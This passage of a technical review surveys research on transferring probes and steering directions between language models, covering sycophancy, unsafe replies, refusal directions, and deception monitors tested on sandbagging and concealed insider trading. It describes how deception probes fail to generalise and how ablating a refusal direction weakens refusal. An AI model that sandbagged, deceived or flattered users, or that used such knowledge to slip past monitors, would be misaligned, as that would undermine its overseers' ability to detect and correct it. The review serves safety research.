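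The explanation lies in *d′*, the distance between the classes in standard deviations. Along a unit direction *w*, it is

*d′* = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖ cos θ / σ

where θ is the angle between *w* and the mean difference, and σ is the scatter within the classes along *w*. A small cosine brings the class averages closer together, but this does no harm if the scatter shrinks by about as much.

For example, suppose the class averages lie 10 apart along the native mean-difference probe, with a standard deviation of 9. The AUROC is then 0.78. Along a carried probe at a cosine of 0.13, the averages are only 1.3 apart. If the standard deviation along that direction is 1.25, the AUROC is 0.77, a retention of 95%.

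The mean difference ignores how much each class varies, so much of its length can lie along directions where both classes vary widely. A carried probe that misses those directions can still separate the classes almost as well. The native and carried probes point in different directions, and noise from having only 108 training problems doesn't fully explain this. Correcting for that noise and for the limited number of anchors raised their agreement only to about 0.21.

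A carried probe can therefore work even if its cosine with the native probe is low. Transfer also does not require the models to share a single "difficulty direction", since several directions in the new model can separate the same problems.

### Choosing the anchors

If neutral anchors are a problem because they vary too little along the probe's direction, then anchors that vary more along it should help, and they should help ridge-type maps most. Alpman and Altun tested this with the shortcut described earlier, in which ridge regression learns to imitate the old probe's scores directly. These are the average AUROCs for mean-difference probes on the four main tasks, with up to 600 anchors:

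| Anchors | Procrustes map | Imitating the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | 0.878 | 0.850 |
| Mix of prose, code, dialogue and other languages | 0.880 | 0.867 |
| Unlabelled texts from the probe's own domain | 0.902 | 0.903 |

Ridge regression was no longer at a disadvantage once the anchors came from the probe's own domain. For logistic probes on the deepset injections, imitation was even slightly ahead, at 0.972 to 0.956, though that difference is within the uncertainty. I think this is the best evidence for the shrinkage explanation, because the anchors' variation changed while the probes stayed the same.

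The variety of the anchors can matter more than their number. On the deepset injections, carried logistic probes reached an AUROC of 0.913 with 5,000 Wikipedia sentences as anchors and 0.944 with 600 mixed anchors. Using a single kind of text can also make results worse, as when dialogue-only anchors lowered the score for true answers from 0.806 to 0.778.

Anchors from the probe's own domain raised the score for true answers to 0.857. Some of that gain probably comes from the format, since these anchors used the same question-and-answer template as the test. This is not a problem for someone who already has unlabelled traffic from the new model, because that traffic has the right format.

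### Averaging over source models

A simple model shows how much one can expect to gain from averaging probes carried from several old models. Suppose each carried probe has a cosine of *c* with the native one, and the rest of each probe is an independent error. The average of *k* such probes has a cosine of

*c* / √(*c*² + (1 − *c*²)/*k*)

With *c* = 0.4, this gives 0.53 for two sources and 0.60 for three, so the third source adds less than the second, as in Alpman and Altun's tests. All the probes share the same target and anchors, so their errors are not really independent and actual gains should be smaller.

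The averages matched the best single source model on harmful and unsafe requests and came within about 0.01 AUROC of it on the other two tasks. This is useful because you can't tell which source is best without labels. A single logistic probe trained on the pooled activations of all the source models gave less consistent results. It reached 0.85 for true answers, better than averaging, but only 0.92 for unsafe requests, where averaging reached 0.98.

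### Refusal in a low-variance channel

The evidence so far suggests that a safety signal is hard to carry if it varies little on ordinary text. Refusal may be such a signal. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found a refusal direction in OLMo-3-7B by comparing its activations on requests it refused and requests it answered. This direction was at the very bottom when the residual stream's directions were ranked by variance. GPT-OSS-20B's refusal signal was in the lowest tenth.

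Post-training seems to have put it there. The same contrast in the OLMo-3 base model gave a direction at the 37th percentile, and its cosine with the post-trained direction was only 0.155. Reblitz-Richardson measured the refusal decision at the token just before the reply, where the activations of four models spread over only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. If a map were fitted by least squares at that token, nearly all of its measured fit would come from matching about a dozen directions.

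Reblitz-Richardson did not carry anything between models, but the result suggests that a ridge map fitted on neutral text should shrink the refusal direction severely, and that a rotation should carry it better. But if each company's post-training builds the refusal direction from scratch in a low-variance part of the space, the directions in two models may not correspond, and then no map fitted on neutral text would connect them.

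Results for harmfulness probes are consistent with this. Alpman and Altun carried probes for unsafe requests into OLMo-3-7B with a median AUROC of 0.970, close to the native 0.983. Their labels mark whether a request is unsafe, whereas Reblitz-Richardson's contrast depends on whether the model refused. A model can represent harm along directions that many models share, while its refusals depend on a direction specific to that model.

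## Carrying probes for the model's own behaviour

Given the same prompt, one model may give in to a user's wrong opinion, write an unsafe reply or solve a problem correctly while another does not. A probe for such behaviour can therefore fail in a new model even if the map between the two models is perfect.

### When two models disagree about the label

Suppose we run 100 prompts through an old model and a new one. Both give in to the user on 35 prompts, neither does on 35, only the old model does on 15, and only the new model does on 15. Each model therefore gives in on 50 prompts, and the two behave differently on 30. Suppose also that the old model's probe predicts the old model's behaviour perfectly and that the map reproduces the probe's scores exactly.

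To get the AUROC in the new model, we compare each of the 50 prompts where the new model gives in with each of the 50 where it doesn't, which makes 2,500 pairs:

| Prompt where the new model gives in | Prompt where it does not | Pairs | Ranking by the carried probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models give in | Neither gives in | 35 × 35 = 1,225 | Right |
| Only the new model gives in | Only the old model gives in | 15 × 15 = 225 | Wrong |
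| Both models give in | Only the old model gives in | 35 × 15 = 525 | Depends on the scores |
| Only the new model gives in | Neither gives in | 15 × 35 = 525 | Depends on the scores |

If the probe outputs only yes or no, the last two rows are ties, and each tie counts as half a correct pair. The AUROC is then (1,225 + 525) / 2,500 = 0.70. With balanced labels, the AUROC of such a probe always equals 1 minus the share of prompts on which the models differ. If a native probe scored 0.95, retention would be 44%, even though nothing is wrong with the map.

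A probe that gives graded scores can achieve an AUROC above 0.70. The two models probably disagree mostly on borderline prompts, where the old model only just gave in or only just held out. If the old probe scores all of those prompts near its threshold, it ranks the pairs in the last two rows correctly and its AUROC is 2,275 / 2,500 = 0.91. In the worst case, it ranks all of those pairs wrongly and its AUROC is 0.49. The highest possible AUROC for a probe that predicts the old model perfectly is therefore 0.91, or 0.70 if the probe outputs only yes or no.

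A carried probe can avoid this limit because it runs on the new model's activations. If those activations contain the new model's own decision, along a direction that the map matches to the old model's decision direction, the probe's score will follow the new model's behaviour even when the two models disagree.

### Giving in to a user's opinion

Alpman and Altun tested probes for sycophancy, using prompts in which a user's stated opinion favours one of two answers. The label is 1 if the model changes its answer to match the user. They collected these labels separately for each of four Qwen and Gemma models, with 300 prompts for training and 300 about other claims for testing.

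Across the 12 pairs of models, logistic probes fell from a native AUROC of 0.82 to 0.62 when carried to the other model, and mean-difference probes fell from 0.78 to 0.71. The logistic probes kept about 39% of their AUROC above chance (0.5), and the mean-difference probes kept about 74%.

To find the cause of any drop in AUROC, Alpman and Altun also ran each old probe on the old model's activations and compared its scores with the *new* model's labels. This step uses no map, so a drop here comes from the two models behaving differently. Any further drop when the probe runs on the new model's activations comes from losing the probe's direction in transfer.

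| Prompts and probe | Old model, its own labels | Old model, new model's labels | Carried to the new model | Loss from disagreement | Loss of direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 300, logistic | 0.822 | 0.695 | 0.624 | 64% | 36% |
| All 300, mean difference | 0.781 | 0.758 | 0.707 | 31% | 69% |
| Shared, logistic | 0.907 | 0.715 | 0.527 | 51% | 49% |
| Shared, mean difference | 0.913 | 0.800 | 0.798 | 98% | 2% |

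The "shared" prompts are apparently those where the user's opinion contradicts the answer that both models would give on their own, so both could give in. The two models' labels agreed on 69.8% of these prompts, almost the same as in the worked example, but only modestly above the roughly 59% expected by chance. Even so, the old mean-difference probe ranked the new model's behaviour with an AUROC of 0.80, so its graded scores contained more information than the old model's yes-or-no labels. Perhaps some claims make every model more likely to give in.

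On the shared prompts, the mean-difference probe lost almost no performance in transfer, and a better map could not have helped it much. The logistic probe lost as much performance from the transfer as from disagreement, and it ended up performing close to chance.

The percentages for all 300 prompts are quite different, and they are uncertain. For the mean-difference probe, the confidence interval for the loss of direction runs from 0.001 to 0.101 AUROC, and the interval for disagreement includes zero. The test also uses only 32 claims. The advantage of the mean difference over logistic regression is probably more reliable than the exact split.

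### Choices, unsafe replies and correct solutions

Bakker and Louizos ran the broadest test of behaviour probes, using angles to shared anchors instead of a fitted map. They tested four kinds of probe:

- Which option a model is about to choose in a multiple-choice quiz. The quizzes came from TruthfulQA, SciQ (science questions) and MMLU (general knowledge), each with two or four options.
- Which option is correct. This is a property of the question, so it serves as a comparison.
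- Whether a model's reply is unsafe. Each model wrote its own replies to 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails and 1,000 from Toxic-chat, and a moderation model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, labelled them.
- Whether a model will solve a competition mathematics problem, judged from the first 128 tokens of its solution.

The quizzes and the safety task used six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The mathematics task used four models, because several of the six solved too few problems. Each model in turn was the target, and the others supplied the probes. Bakker and Louizos report the average over all sources and the result for the source whose probe worked best on the other source models, which can be chosen without labels from the target.

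| Probe | Native AUROC | Carried, average source | Carried, chosen source | Retention, chosen source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option the model will choose | 0.996–1.000 | 0.970–1.000 | 0.983–0.999 | 99% |
| Correct option | 0.841–0.994 | 0.725–0.992 | 0.731–0.993 | 91% |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 | 81% |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 | 90% |
| Correct solution, MATH-500 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 | 88% |

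Retention averages 85% across the two safety rows, the lowest of the four kinds. These figures compare carried probes with native probes that also use anchor similarities. Ordinary native probes did slightly better than those on BeaverTails (0.965) and worse on mathematics (0.779), where the carried probe matched the ordinary ones.

The first row looks like a counterexample to the ceiling, because the carried probes were almost perfect even though the label describes only the model's own behaviour and the models behaved differently. Llama-3.2-3B got 56% of the two-option TruthfulQA questions right and the other five models averaged about 71%, so it must have chosen differently from a typical one of them on at least 15% of the questions.

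The probes could be carried to another model because they read the activations just before the model outputs its answer. By then the activations already encode the choice, as they must in the last layers, because the next token depends on it. A sycophancy probe reads activations at the same point, but its label depends on how the answer compares with the one the model would have given if the user had expressed no opinion. The model need not represent that comparison. The near-perfect result is therefore good evidence that models encode an imminent choice in compatible ways, but weak evidence that probes for harder-to-read behaviour can also be carried.

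The safety task is also easier than it sounds because the probe averages over the tokens of the reply, which already contains the behaviour. Llama Guard assigns the label from the same text. This makes the task closer to classifying a text than to predicting what a model will do, although each model wrote its own replies.

The carried safety probes also lost more performance in practice than their AUROC suggests. When 10% of safe replies were wrongly flagged, native probes caught 82% of the unsafe BeaverTails replies, while probes carried from the chosen source caught 64%. On Toxic-chat, native probes caught 66% and carried ones caught 53%. The source model also mattered a lot. On BeaverTails, a probe carried from Llama-3.1-8B to Mistral-7B scored 0.83, while one carried the other way scored 0.43.

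Only the mathematics task requires a real prediction. Llama-3.1-8B solved 43% of the test problems and the other three models solved 81 to 85%, so its results differed from each of theirs on at least 37% of the problems. The carried probes still averaged 0.75. This may be because they mostly detect how hard a problem is. If the same problems are hard for all the models, and the models differ only in how hard a problem must be before they fail, then a ranking by difficulty works for all of them even though their labels often disagree. The results for native probes are consistent with this. They did no better after 256 tokens (0.809) than after 64 (0.813), so having more of the solution added little. Alpman and Altun's probes for hard mathematics problems, which use only the question, also carried well.

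### Readable in the new model, but not by the carried probe

Bakker and Louizos also carried their probes to models from outside the original groups. They then trained native probes on the same models to check whether the information was present in them. Several carried probes failed on models where the native probes worked.

The clearest failure is the mathematics probe on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, where carried probes scored 0.52 to 0.53 and native ones 0.79. Carried probes for the correct quiz option averaged 0.94 on the same model, so it was not generally incompatible. Bakker and Louizos point out that GPT-OSS is the only model in the mathematics test that sends each token through a few specialised sub-networks, called experts, and that this may contribute. The reasoning mode they ran it in may also have contributed, because its first 128 tokens may have been preliminary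 working rather than the start of a written solution. Whatever the cause, the failure counts against the idea that these probes detect only the difficulty of the problem, because a probe for difficulty should have carried over.

TruthfulQA on Llama-3.2-3B is a stranger case, because the correct options are the same for every model. Yet all the carried probes were near chance, averaging 0.46, while the native probe remained strong.

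The target model's accuracy may explain part of this. In a model that usually answers correctly, the correct option is nearly always the one it is about to choose, so a probe trained to detect the correct option will also partly learn to detect the model's choice. The part that detects the choice carries very well. But Llama-3.2-3B was right on only 56% of these questions, so a yes-or-no probe for its choice would have an AUROC of only about 0.56 for the correct option. This would also explain why, across all the quizzes, carried probes did better the more accurate the target model was (a rank correlation of 0.98). Bakker and Louizos did not test this explanation, and more accurate models may also represent the correct answer in a more similar way.

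The results for unsafe replies in newer models are mixed:

| New model | Prompts | Share of replies that were unsafe | Native AUROC | Carried AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | BeaverTails | 1.0% | 0.951 | 0.792 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | BeaverTails | 1.5% | 0.852 | 0.575 |
| Gemma-3-12B | BeaverTails | 4.8% | 0.856 | 0.630 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Toxic-chat | 9.0% | 0.896 | 0.876 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Toxic-chat | 10.3% | 0.731 | 0.669 |
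| Gemma-3-12B | Toxic-chat | 11.8% | 0.869 | 0.726 |

The BeaverTails rows are weak evidence. With 200 test prompts, an unsafe rate of 1.0 to 4.8% means about two to ten unsafe replies, and one of the three OLMo test sets contained none. The GPT-OSS figure has a standard error of 0.126. The Toxic-chat rows are based on about twenty unsafe replies each. In those rows, the probe seems to have carried well to OLMo and less well to Gemma-3, though the Gemma-3 figure has a standard error of 0.114.

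Newer models write fewer unsafe replies, so anyone checking a probe carried to one has to collect more replies to get enough unsafe ones for a measurement.

### Deception probes on a single model

A carried probe would be most valuable for detecting deception, because labels for it are so hard to get. The best-known result is from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who worked with one model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained probes on pairs of instructions to be honest or deceptive and on short roleplaying scenarios, then tested the probes on situations that looked quite different, such as the model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging).

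The probe's AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged this too weak to be a robust defence against deception.

Results on smaller models in 2026 were much worse. An independent researcher took three of the same datasets (roleplaying, insider trading and sandbagging) and ran the 70B model's responses through five Llama and Gemma-2 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Probes averaged 0.88 to 0.91 on the dataset they were trained on, but only 0.468 on the other two.

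One extreme case lowers that average. Probes trained on roleplaying and tested on sandbagging scored between 0.157 and 0.273 in all five models, so they usually ranked honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones. The other 25 results averaged about 0.52, which is about as good as guessing.

The format of the data is an obvious possible explanation. The roleplaying dataset consists of free conversation, while the sandbagging dataset consists of multiple-choice answers. Probes trained and tested on sandbagging scored 0.99 or more even in the 1-billion-parameter model, which suggests that something superficial separates the two classes in that dataset.

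Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, also trained a logistic probe on the roleplaying data, using Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 0.61 on sandbagging, while the independent researcher got 0.157 with the same model and datasets. Both averaged the activations over the response. The most visible difference is that Yoo and Skapars used layer 15 of 32, which earlier work had found best for generalising between datasets, while the independent researcher used a layer about a quarter of the way through the model. If a change of layer can turn a weak probe into a backwards one, neither score is strong evidence of how the model represents deception.

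None of this refutes the 70B result, and the independent researcher reproduced all nine published AUROCs exactly from the released scores. Larger models may represent deception more consistently. The instruction pairs may also be better training data than roleplaying, the only training set Yoo and Skapars used. Nobody has yet distinguished between these explanations.

### Attempts to make the probes generalise

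One response is to choose training data that matches the kind of deception one is worried about. Natarajan and colleagues found that the prompt pair accounted for most of the variation between probes, which supports this. But this approach requires knowing in advance what form the deception will take. If probes fail because they learn the format, training on the same contrast in several formats and writing styles might also help.

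Yoo and Skapars kept the training data but restricted what the probe could use. They found the 100 directions along which the roleplaying activations vary most, called principal components, and tested whether a probe limited to a few of them would generalise better. Their three test datasets cover a report that conceals insider trading, a later denial of it, and sandbagging.

| AUROC on the new dataset | Insider trading, report | Insider trading, denial | Sandbagging |
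|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary roleplaying probe | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
| Roleplaying probe, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | little change | 0.662 |
| Probe trained on the new dataset, all 100 components | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |

The bottom row shows that the information was available in all three cases. The roleplaying probe had just learned the wrong direction.

Yoo and Skapars then added components one at a time, each time keeping the one that most improved the AUROC on the new dataset. The weights still came only from roleplaying data. Probes with 7 to 15 components reached 0.93 on the concealed report and 0.83 on sandbagging. The search needs labels from the new dataset, so it isn't a usable method, but it shows that a few of the roleplaying components support a more general probe.

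Those components are difficult to find without labels. Picking the components with the largest variance did not work on the two harder datasets, and neither did picking those that the roleplaying probe weighted most heavily. So Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the eight texts that scored highest and the eight that scored lowest on each component, and asked it to describe the contrast and rate how well that contrast would generalise. Using the 19 components that received the top rating in each of two runs closed 78% of the gap to the label-based search on the concealed report, but only 25% on sandbagging.

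The gain on the concealed report is large, though it comes from one model and one training set. The sandbagging probe is still too weak to use. Sandbagging is the case that differs most from the training data, and a deception monitor has to work on cases unlike those it was trained on.

### What there would be to carry

A map can at best reproduce a probe's scores in its original model. If a roleplaying probe scores 0.61 on sandbagging in the old model, a perfect copy will score 0.61 on the same texts and labels in the new one. A map therefore cannot fix a deception probe that fails to generalise in its original model.

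Averaging probes from several old models helped with properties of the text, but it is unlikely to fix this because it only cancels errors that differ between models. The independent researcher's roleplaying probes were backwards on sandbagging in all five models, so the error seems to come from the data, and averaging would preserve it.

Bakker and Louizos's safety probes allow a rough comparison of the two kinds of loss, because they changed the dataset and the model separately:

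| AUROC for unsafe replies | Tested on Toxic-chat | Tested on BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same dataset, same model | 0.875 | 0.949 |
| Trained on the other dataset, same model | 0.702 | 0.855 |
| Trained on the other dataset, carried to a new model | 0.651 | 0.796 |

In both directions, changing the dataset reduced the probe's performance more than then changing the model did. If deception probes behave similarly, improving the training data would help more than improving the maps.

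No published study appears to have carried a deception probe between models with a fitted map or shared anchors. The closest attempt is a side experiment by the independent researcher, who used only some of the coordinates of the released 70B probe so that it would fit the smaller models. The reduced probe scored 0.45 to 0.49 on average, as one would expect without a map.

When someone runs this test, the result will depend heavily on what "deception" means in it. In instructed lying, the prompt tells the model to deceive. Every model gets the same instruction in its prompt, so a probe for it is close to an input-property probe. It would probably carry well, as the probes for harmful requests did. That would show that both models represent an instruction to lie in a similar way, which is useful for detecting such instructions. It would not show whether the probe can detect a model lying without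 being told to.

Strategic deception is different because nobody tells the model to deceive. It deceives because doing so serves some goal in the situation, and another model in the same situation may answer honestly or lack the knowledge needed to deceive. Giving both models the same deceptive transcript doesn't solve this problem. A small model processing a lie that a 70B model wrote isn't itself deceiving anyone, so a probe that works there has only detected deceptive text.

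A proper test would put both models in the same scenarios, let each write its own responses, and label each response according to that model's knowledge and behaviour. It would also use different scenarios for training and testing, and compare the carried probe with one trained directly on the second model, using the same split for both. Otherwise a probe that had learned only the format of the training data could work perfectly on the second model and look like a success.

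## Whether a carried refusal direction still controls refusal

A carried probe can detect harmful requests from something that merely accompanies refusal, such as alarming vocabulary. A steering test checks whether the direction affects the new model. The researcher adds or removes the carried direction and counts how often the model refuses. The result is evidence that the direction controls refusal if the refusal rate changes about as much as it does with the model's own direction, and changes little with a random direction of the same size.

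Even within one model, a good probe can steer weakly. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, the best truthfulness probes moved the models' answers only 21 to 64% as much as the mean difference did. Gemma-3-12B's mean difference is a poor probe for truthfulness, but it steers Gemma about as strongly as Qwen's mean difference steers Qwen.

### Early successes

Oozeer and colleagues, in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025), used learned maps to carry interventions for two safety tasks, refusing harmful requests and removing a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off). According to Bello, Das and colleagues, in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), Oozeer and colleagues relied mainly on a nonlinear autoencoder and had mixed or negative results with affine maps. Oozeer and colleagues also trained the map on the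 same data that produced the steering vectors.

Bello and colleagues used an affine map, fitted on general text and chat conversations, to carry a refusal direction between two sizes of one family, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The carried direction changed refusal about as much as the native one did. The evidence is thin, with 15 responses for each steering strength, and they chose the layers by first finding where steering worked in both models. Their formula, as written, also adds the map's offset to the carried direction. The offset should cancel for a steering direction, and adding it gives all carried directions a shared component unrelated to refusal.

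Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a linear map between two models without running any text through them. Models with the same tokeniser score the same list of tokens, so Lee and colleagues could fit the map to the two models' scoring vectors for 100,000 tokens. They then used it on hidden layers to carry directions for refusal, sycophancy and five other behaviours from Llama-3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

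Kim and Han carried a refusal direction between model families by steering Mistral-7B with a back-projected direction averaged over Llama, Qwen, Phi and Gemma-2. The refusal rate rose by 0.22 on prompts like those used to define the direction, by 0.43 on JailbreakBench and by 0.46 on XSTest. A random direction had almost no effect, and the carried direction sometimes produced more refusal than Mistral's own direction.

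The 0.22 is the difference between the results of subtracting the direction at full strength and adding it at full strength, and the other two figures are probably measured the same way. The rise from the unsteered model must therefore be smaller, unless subtracting the direction had no effect.

### A flexible map can build the answer

Success of this kind doesn't prove that two models represent refusal in the same way, because the map may have constructed the new model's refusal direction by itself. An extreme case shows how. Suppose someone fits a ridge map on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and harmfulness is the only thing that varies among them. Call the difference between the class averages Δ_A in the old model and Δ_B in the new one. After centring, every activation in A is either Δ_A/2 or −Δ_A/2, and likewise in B. The ridge formula then gives, for any direction *w*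 in A,

*Fw* = *k* (Δ_A · *w*) Δ_B

where *k* is a positive constant. Whatever *w* was, the result points along Δ_B, the new model's own refusal direction, or exactly opposite to it. Steering rescales the direction to a chosen strength, so even a random *w* would control refusal.

Real prompts differ in many other ways, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, fitted ridge maps on harmful and harmless prompts and applied them to random directions. Some of the mapped directions had a cosine of up to 0.515 with the new model's refusal direction. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016.

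Kim and Han's random control doesn't address this problem because they drew the random direction in Mistral itself. The control shows that an arbitrary push doesn't cause refusal, but not what a random direction from the source models would do after the same conversion.

### What the controls show

To address this objection, Bosco and Srinivasan carried refusal directions between ordinary transformers and Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which passes information along the text through a running summary instead of attention. On prompts designed to get around refusal, adding the direction carried from Llama-3.1-8B cut Falcon-Mamba's rate of unsafe answers from 97% to 28.5%. In all six transfers they tried, removing the carried direction weakened refusal roughly as much as removing the model's own direction.

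One control was a random direction sent through the same map. Because the map had pushed random directions towards refusal, the researchers removed the part that lay along the new model's refusal direction before testing it. The corrected control had almost no effect on refusal, whereas the uncorrected one had made the result for one pair of models look unspecific. This shows that the effect needs some component along the refusal direction, but not whether that component came from the old model or from the map.

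A map that only rotates is the better control because it preserves angles. A random direction that is almost perpendicular to the refusal direction in the old model stays almost perpendicular to it after both are carried over. The refusal direction rotated into Falcon-Mamba affected refusal about as much as the model's own. The effect was weaker in RWKV-6, a recurrent model in which random directions also affected refusal considerably. In Zamba2-7B, which mixes attention with state-space layers, the effect was strong at one kind of layer and inconclusive at the other.

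This rules out a map that turns everything into refusal, but a rotation can still send any *one* direction to any other. In the extreme case above, the best rotation sends Δ_A to Δ_B even if the two models have nothing else in common. Bosco and Srinivasan fitted their rotations on harmful and harmless prompts, so the fitting data already contained the contrast that the fit was supposed to find.

This seems to have mattered, because the carried direction had a cosine of 0.998 with Falcon-Mamba's own, whereas the probes that Alpman and Altun carried with rotations fitted on neutral text averaged only 0.43 with native ones. The models and layers differ, but the gap is very large. The close match also required rescaling every coordinate to the same variance before fitting. Without this step, the cosine was 0.68 for the direction carried from Llama and 0.35 for the one from Mistral, and steering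 hardly changed refusal. Rescaling stretches the space, so the complete procedure is not strictly a rotation of the original activations.

Bosco and Srinivasan ran two further checks. When they fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, the carried probe's AUROC fell to 0.33, so the pairing matters. They also left out one category of XSTest prompts at a time, and the carried and native probes did worse on the same categories (0.75 and 0.78 respectively on the hardest). They argue that a map that had only found the new model's refusal direction wouldn't produce this pattern. This isn't convincing, because if the map reproduces the native probe, the copy will fail wherever the native probe fails.

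Fitting the map on text unrelated to harm closes the gap, because the map can't have learned from that text where to put the contrast between harmful and harmless text.

### Steering survives less well than detection

Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on neutral text, but they steered truthfulness and sentiment, not refusal. To compare directions fairly, they set the steering strengths so that every direction changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. They then divided the effect of the carried mean difference by the effect of the native one. Each range below covers the two source models for that target.

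| New model | Truthfulness, steering | Truthfulness, probe | Sentiment, steering | Sentiment, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54–62% | 83–91% | 65–70% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64–69% | 81–89% | 81–93% | 89–91% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 44–53% | 88–89% | 70–72% | 86–91% |

Steering with a carried direction produced 44 to 93% of the native effect, and this percentage was lower than the probe's retention in 11 of 12 cases. Under criteria set before the experiment, a direction counted as strongly shared at 80% or more and weakly shared below 50%. Nine cases were inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between those thresholds. In two cases both the probe and the steering direction carried well, and in one case only the probe did.

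The comparison is rough because a share of AUROC and a share of a steering effect measure different things. When Sadeghi and Becker measured probes by *d′*, which doesn't flatten out near the top as AUROC does, the share for steering was lower than the share for probes in 9 of 12 cases. The maps may also have caused part of the loss, since they fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts poorly, and nobody steered with the rotation used as a control for the probes.

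A third concept, "unknown", is closer to refusal. Sadeghi and Becker found a direction for it that makes a model answer "I don't know" more often. On questions where a model's wrong answers were unstable, the carried direction produced 30 to 79% of the increase in such answers that the native direction produced, while carried probes kept 89 to 96% of native performance. The difference held in all six pairs, whether measured with AUROC or *d′*.

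As with probes, a carried direction can work without resembling the target model's own. The sentiment directions carried into Gemma-3 had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, yet they steered about 70% as strongly as it did. This is probably because most of Gemma's mean difference has little to do with sentiment.

### Unsafe tool calls

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested models that can call tools, for example to filter job applicants or publish a post. Such a model can refuse in words and still propose the harmful call, so they counted calls instead of refusals. They computed their direction from harmful requests alone, weighting each by how often the model had responded with an unsafe call. The direction therefore reflects the model's behaviour rather than the usual contrast between harmful and harmless prompts.

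One study carried a refusal direction from small models to larger ones of the same family, using ridge maps fitted only on harmless tool requests. This avoids the main weakness of Bosco and Srinivasan's maps. Steering away from unsafe tool calls with the carried direction reduced them by 7.7 percentage points in Ministral-3-14B and by 35.2 points in Llama-3.1-70B. Accuracy on legitimate tool tasks changed by less than 3 points. Qwen3.5-27B made no unsafe calls in the trials used to set the steering strength, so there were none to reduce. Steering the other way made all three models less safe. The carried direction had a larger effect than the model's own direction in Qwen and a smaller effect in the other two. These comparisons are loose because each direction had its own steering strength.

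Random directions changed the rate by at most 1.6 points. But Bonás and colleagues built another direction from the same kind of data with shuffled behaviour labels, and in Llama-3.1-70B it reduced safety more than the carried direction did. A direction built from activations on harmful requests may therefore affect the model's behaviour even if it contains no information about which requests the model went along with. Random directions are too weak a control for this effect because they mostly point where activations hardly vary.

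The size of the improvement in Llama is also uncertain. It ranged from 12 to 39 points, depending on which language model judged the calls.

### The refusal direction is only part of the cause

A carried direction can't be expected to control refusal in a model whose own direction doesn't. Arditi and colleagues' directions all worked, but they had picked each one for its effect on refusal. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, picked the layer where harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart, and got very different results in five models:

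| Model | Refusal of harmful requests after removing the direction | Harmless requests refused after adding it | Unsafe tool calls that stopped after restoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Rises | 33% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | Falls | 0% | 20% |
| Command-R-7B | Falls | Unclear, half the replies broke down | 34% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Rises | 1% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Falls slightly | 24% | 13% |

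The last column comes from an experiment in which Gupta and colleagues gave models the same requests in plain chat and with tools available. Of the requests each model refused in chat, between 10 and 52% led to an unsafe call once it had tools. In four of the five models, the activations had a smaller projection onto the refusal direction when tools were available. A low projection predicted an unsafe call in every model, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86. But when the researchers restored the projection to its value in chat, most unsafe calls still went ahead in every model except Gemma. When the calls did stop, the model usually made no call at all instead of a safer one.

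The direction is therefore a fairly good warning sign but a weak means of controlling refusal. Some of the differences between model families may come from how the researchers chose the layers, which were all more than 80% of the way through the model. Removing a refusal direction should barely change a model's predictions on harmless prompts, and only Command-R's direction passed that test. In Qwen and especially Gemma, removal disrupted ordinary predictions so much that the rise in refusal could be a side effect.

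Gupta and colleagues also compared two directions. The usual one is computed from harmful and harmless prompts, and the other from harmful requests that the model either refused or answered. The cosine similarities between them were 0.69 to 0.86, so harmfulness and the decision to refuse overlap a lot in these models but are not the same. This is more encouraging for carrying refusal to another model than the separate, low-variance signal that Reblitz-Richardson found in OLMo-3.

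A model can also distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones but have little refusal behaviour to control. Bosco and Srinivasan found that harmful and harmless prompts were perfectly separable in Codestral-Mamba-7B, a coding model with light safety training. Adding the model's own refusal direction did not make it refuse at any strength that left its output coherent.

### What a steering test adds to a detection test

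For an alarm on harmful prompts, the detection test is what matters. A probe with a high AUROC on varied prompts in the new model is useful whether or not its direction influences anything. Steering isn't obviously a better use of the direction. When Bosco and Srinivasan strengthened refusal on the prompts their detector flagged, the result was no better than returning a fixed refusal message on those prompts.

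Steering can help show whether the carried direction is involved in the model's behaviour or only accompanies it. A clear effect, with proper controls, is evidence that the direction is involved. Finding no effect is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because the cause could be the map, the layer, the steering strength, or a model like Codestral-Mamba. The test also takes more work than it seems to, because someone has to choose a strength and judge the new model's replies.

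The choice of map also matters because a ridge map gives different vectors for steering and for the probe, while a rotation gives the same vector for both. The most informative experiment would therefore carry the refusal direction with a rotation fitted on neutral text, and compare it with the native direction and with random source directions sent through the same rotation. None of the studies described here did all of this.

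## Keeping a probe through updates of the same model

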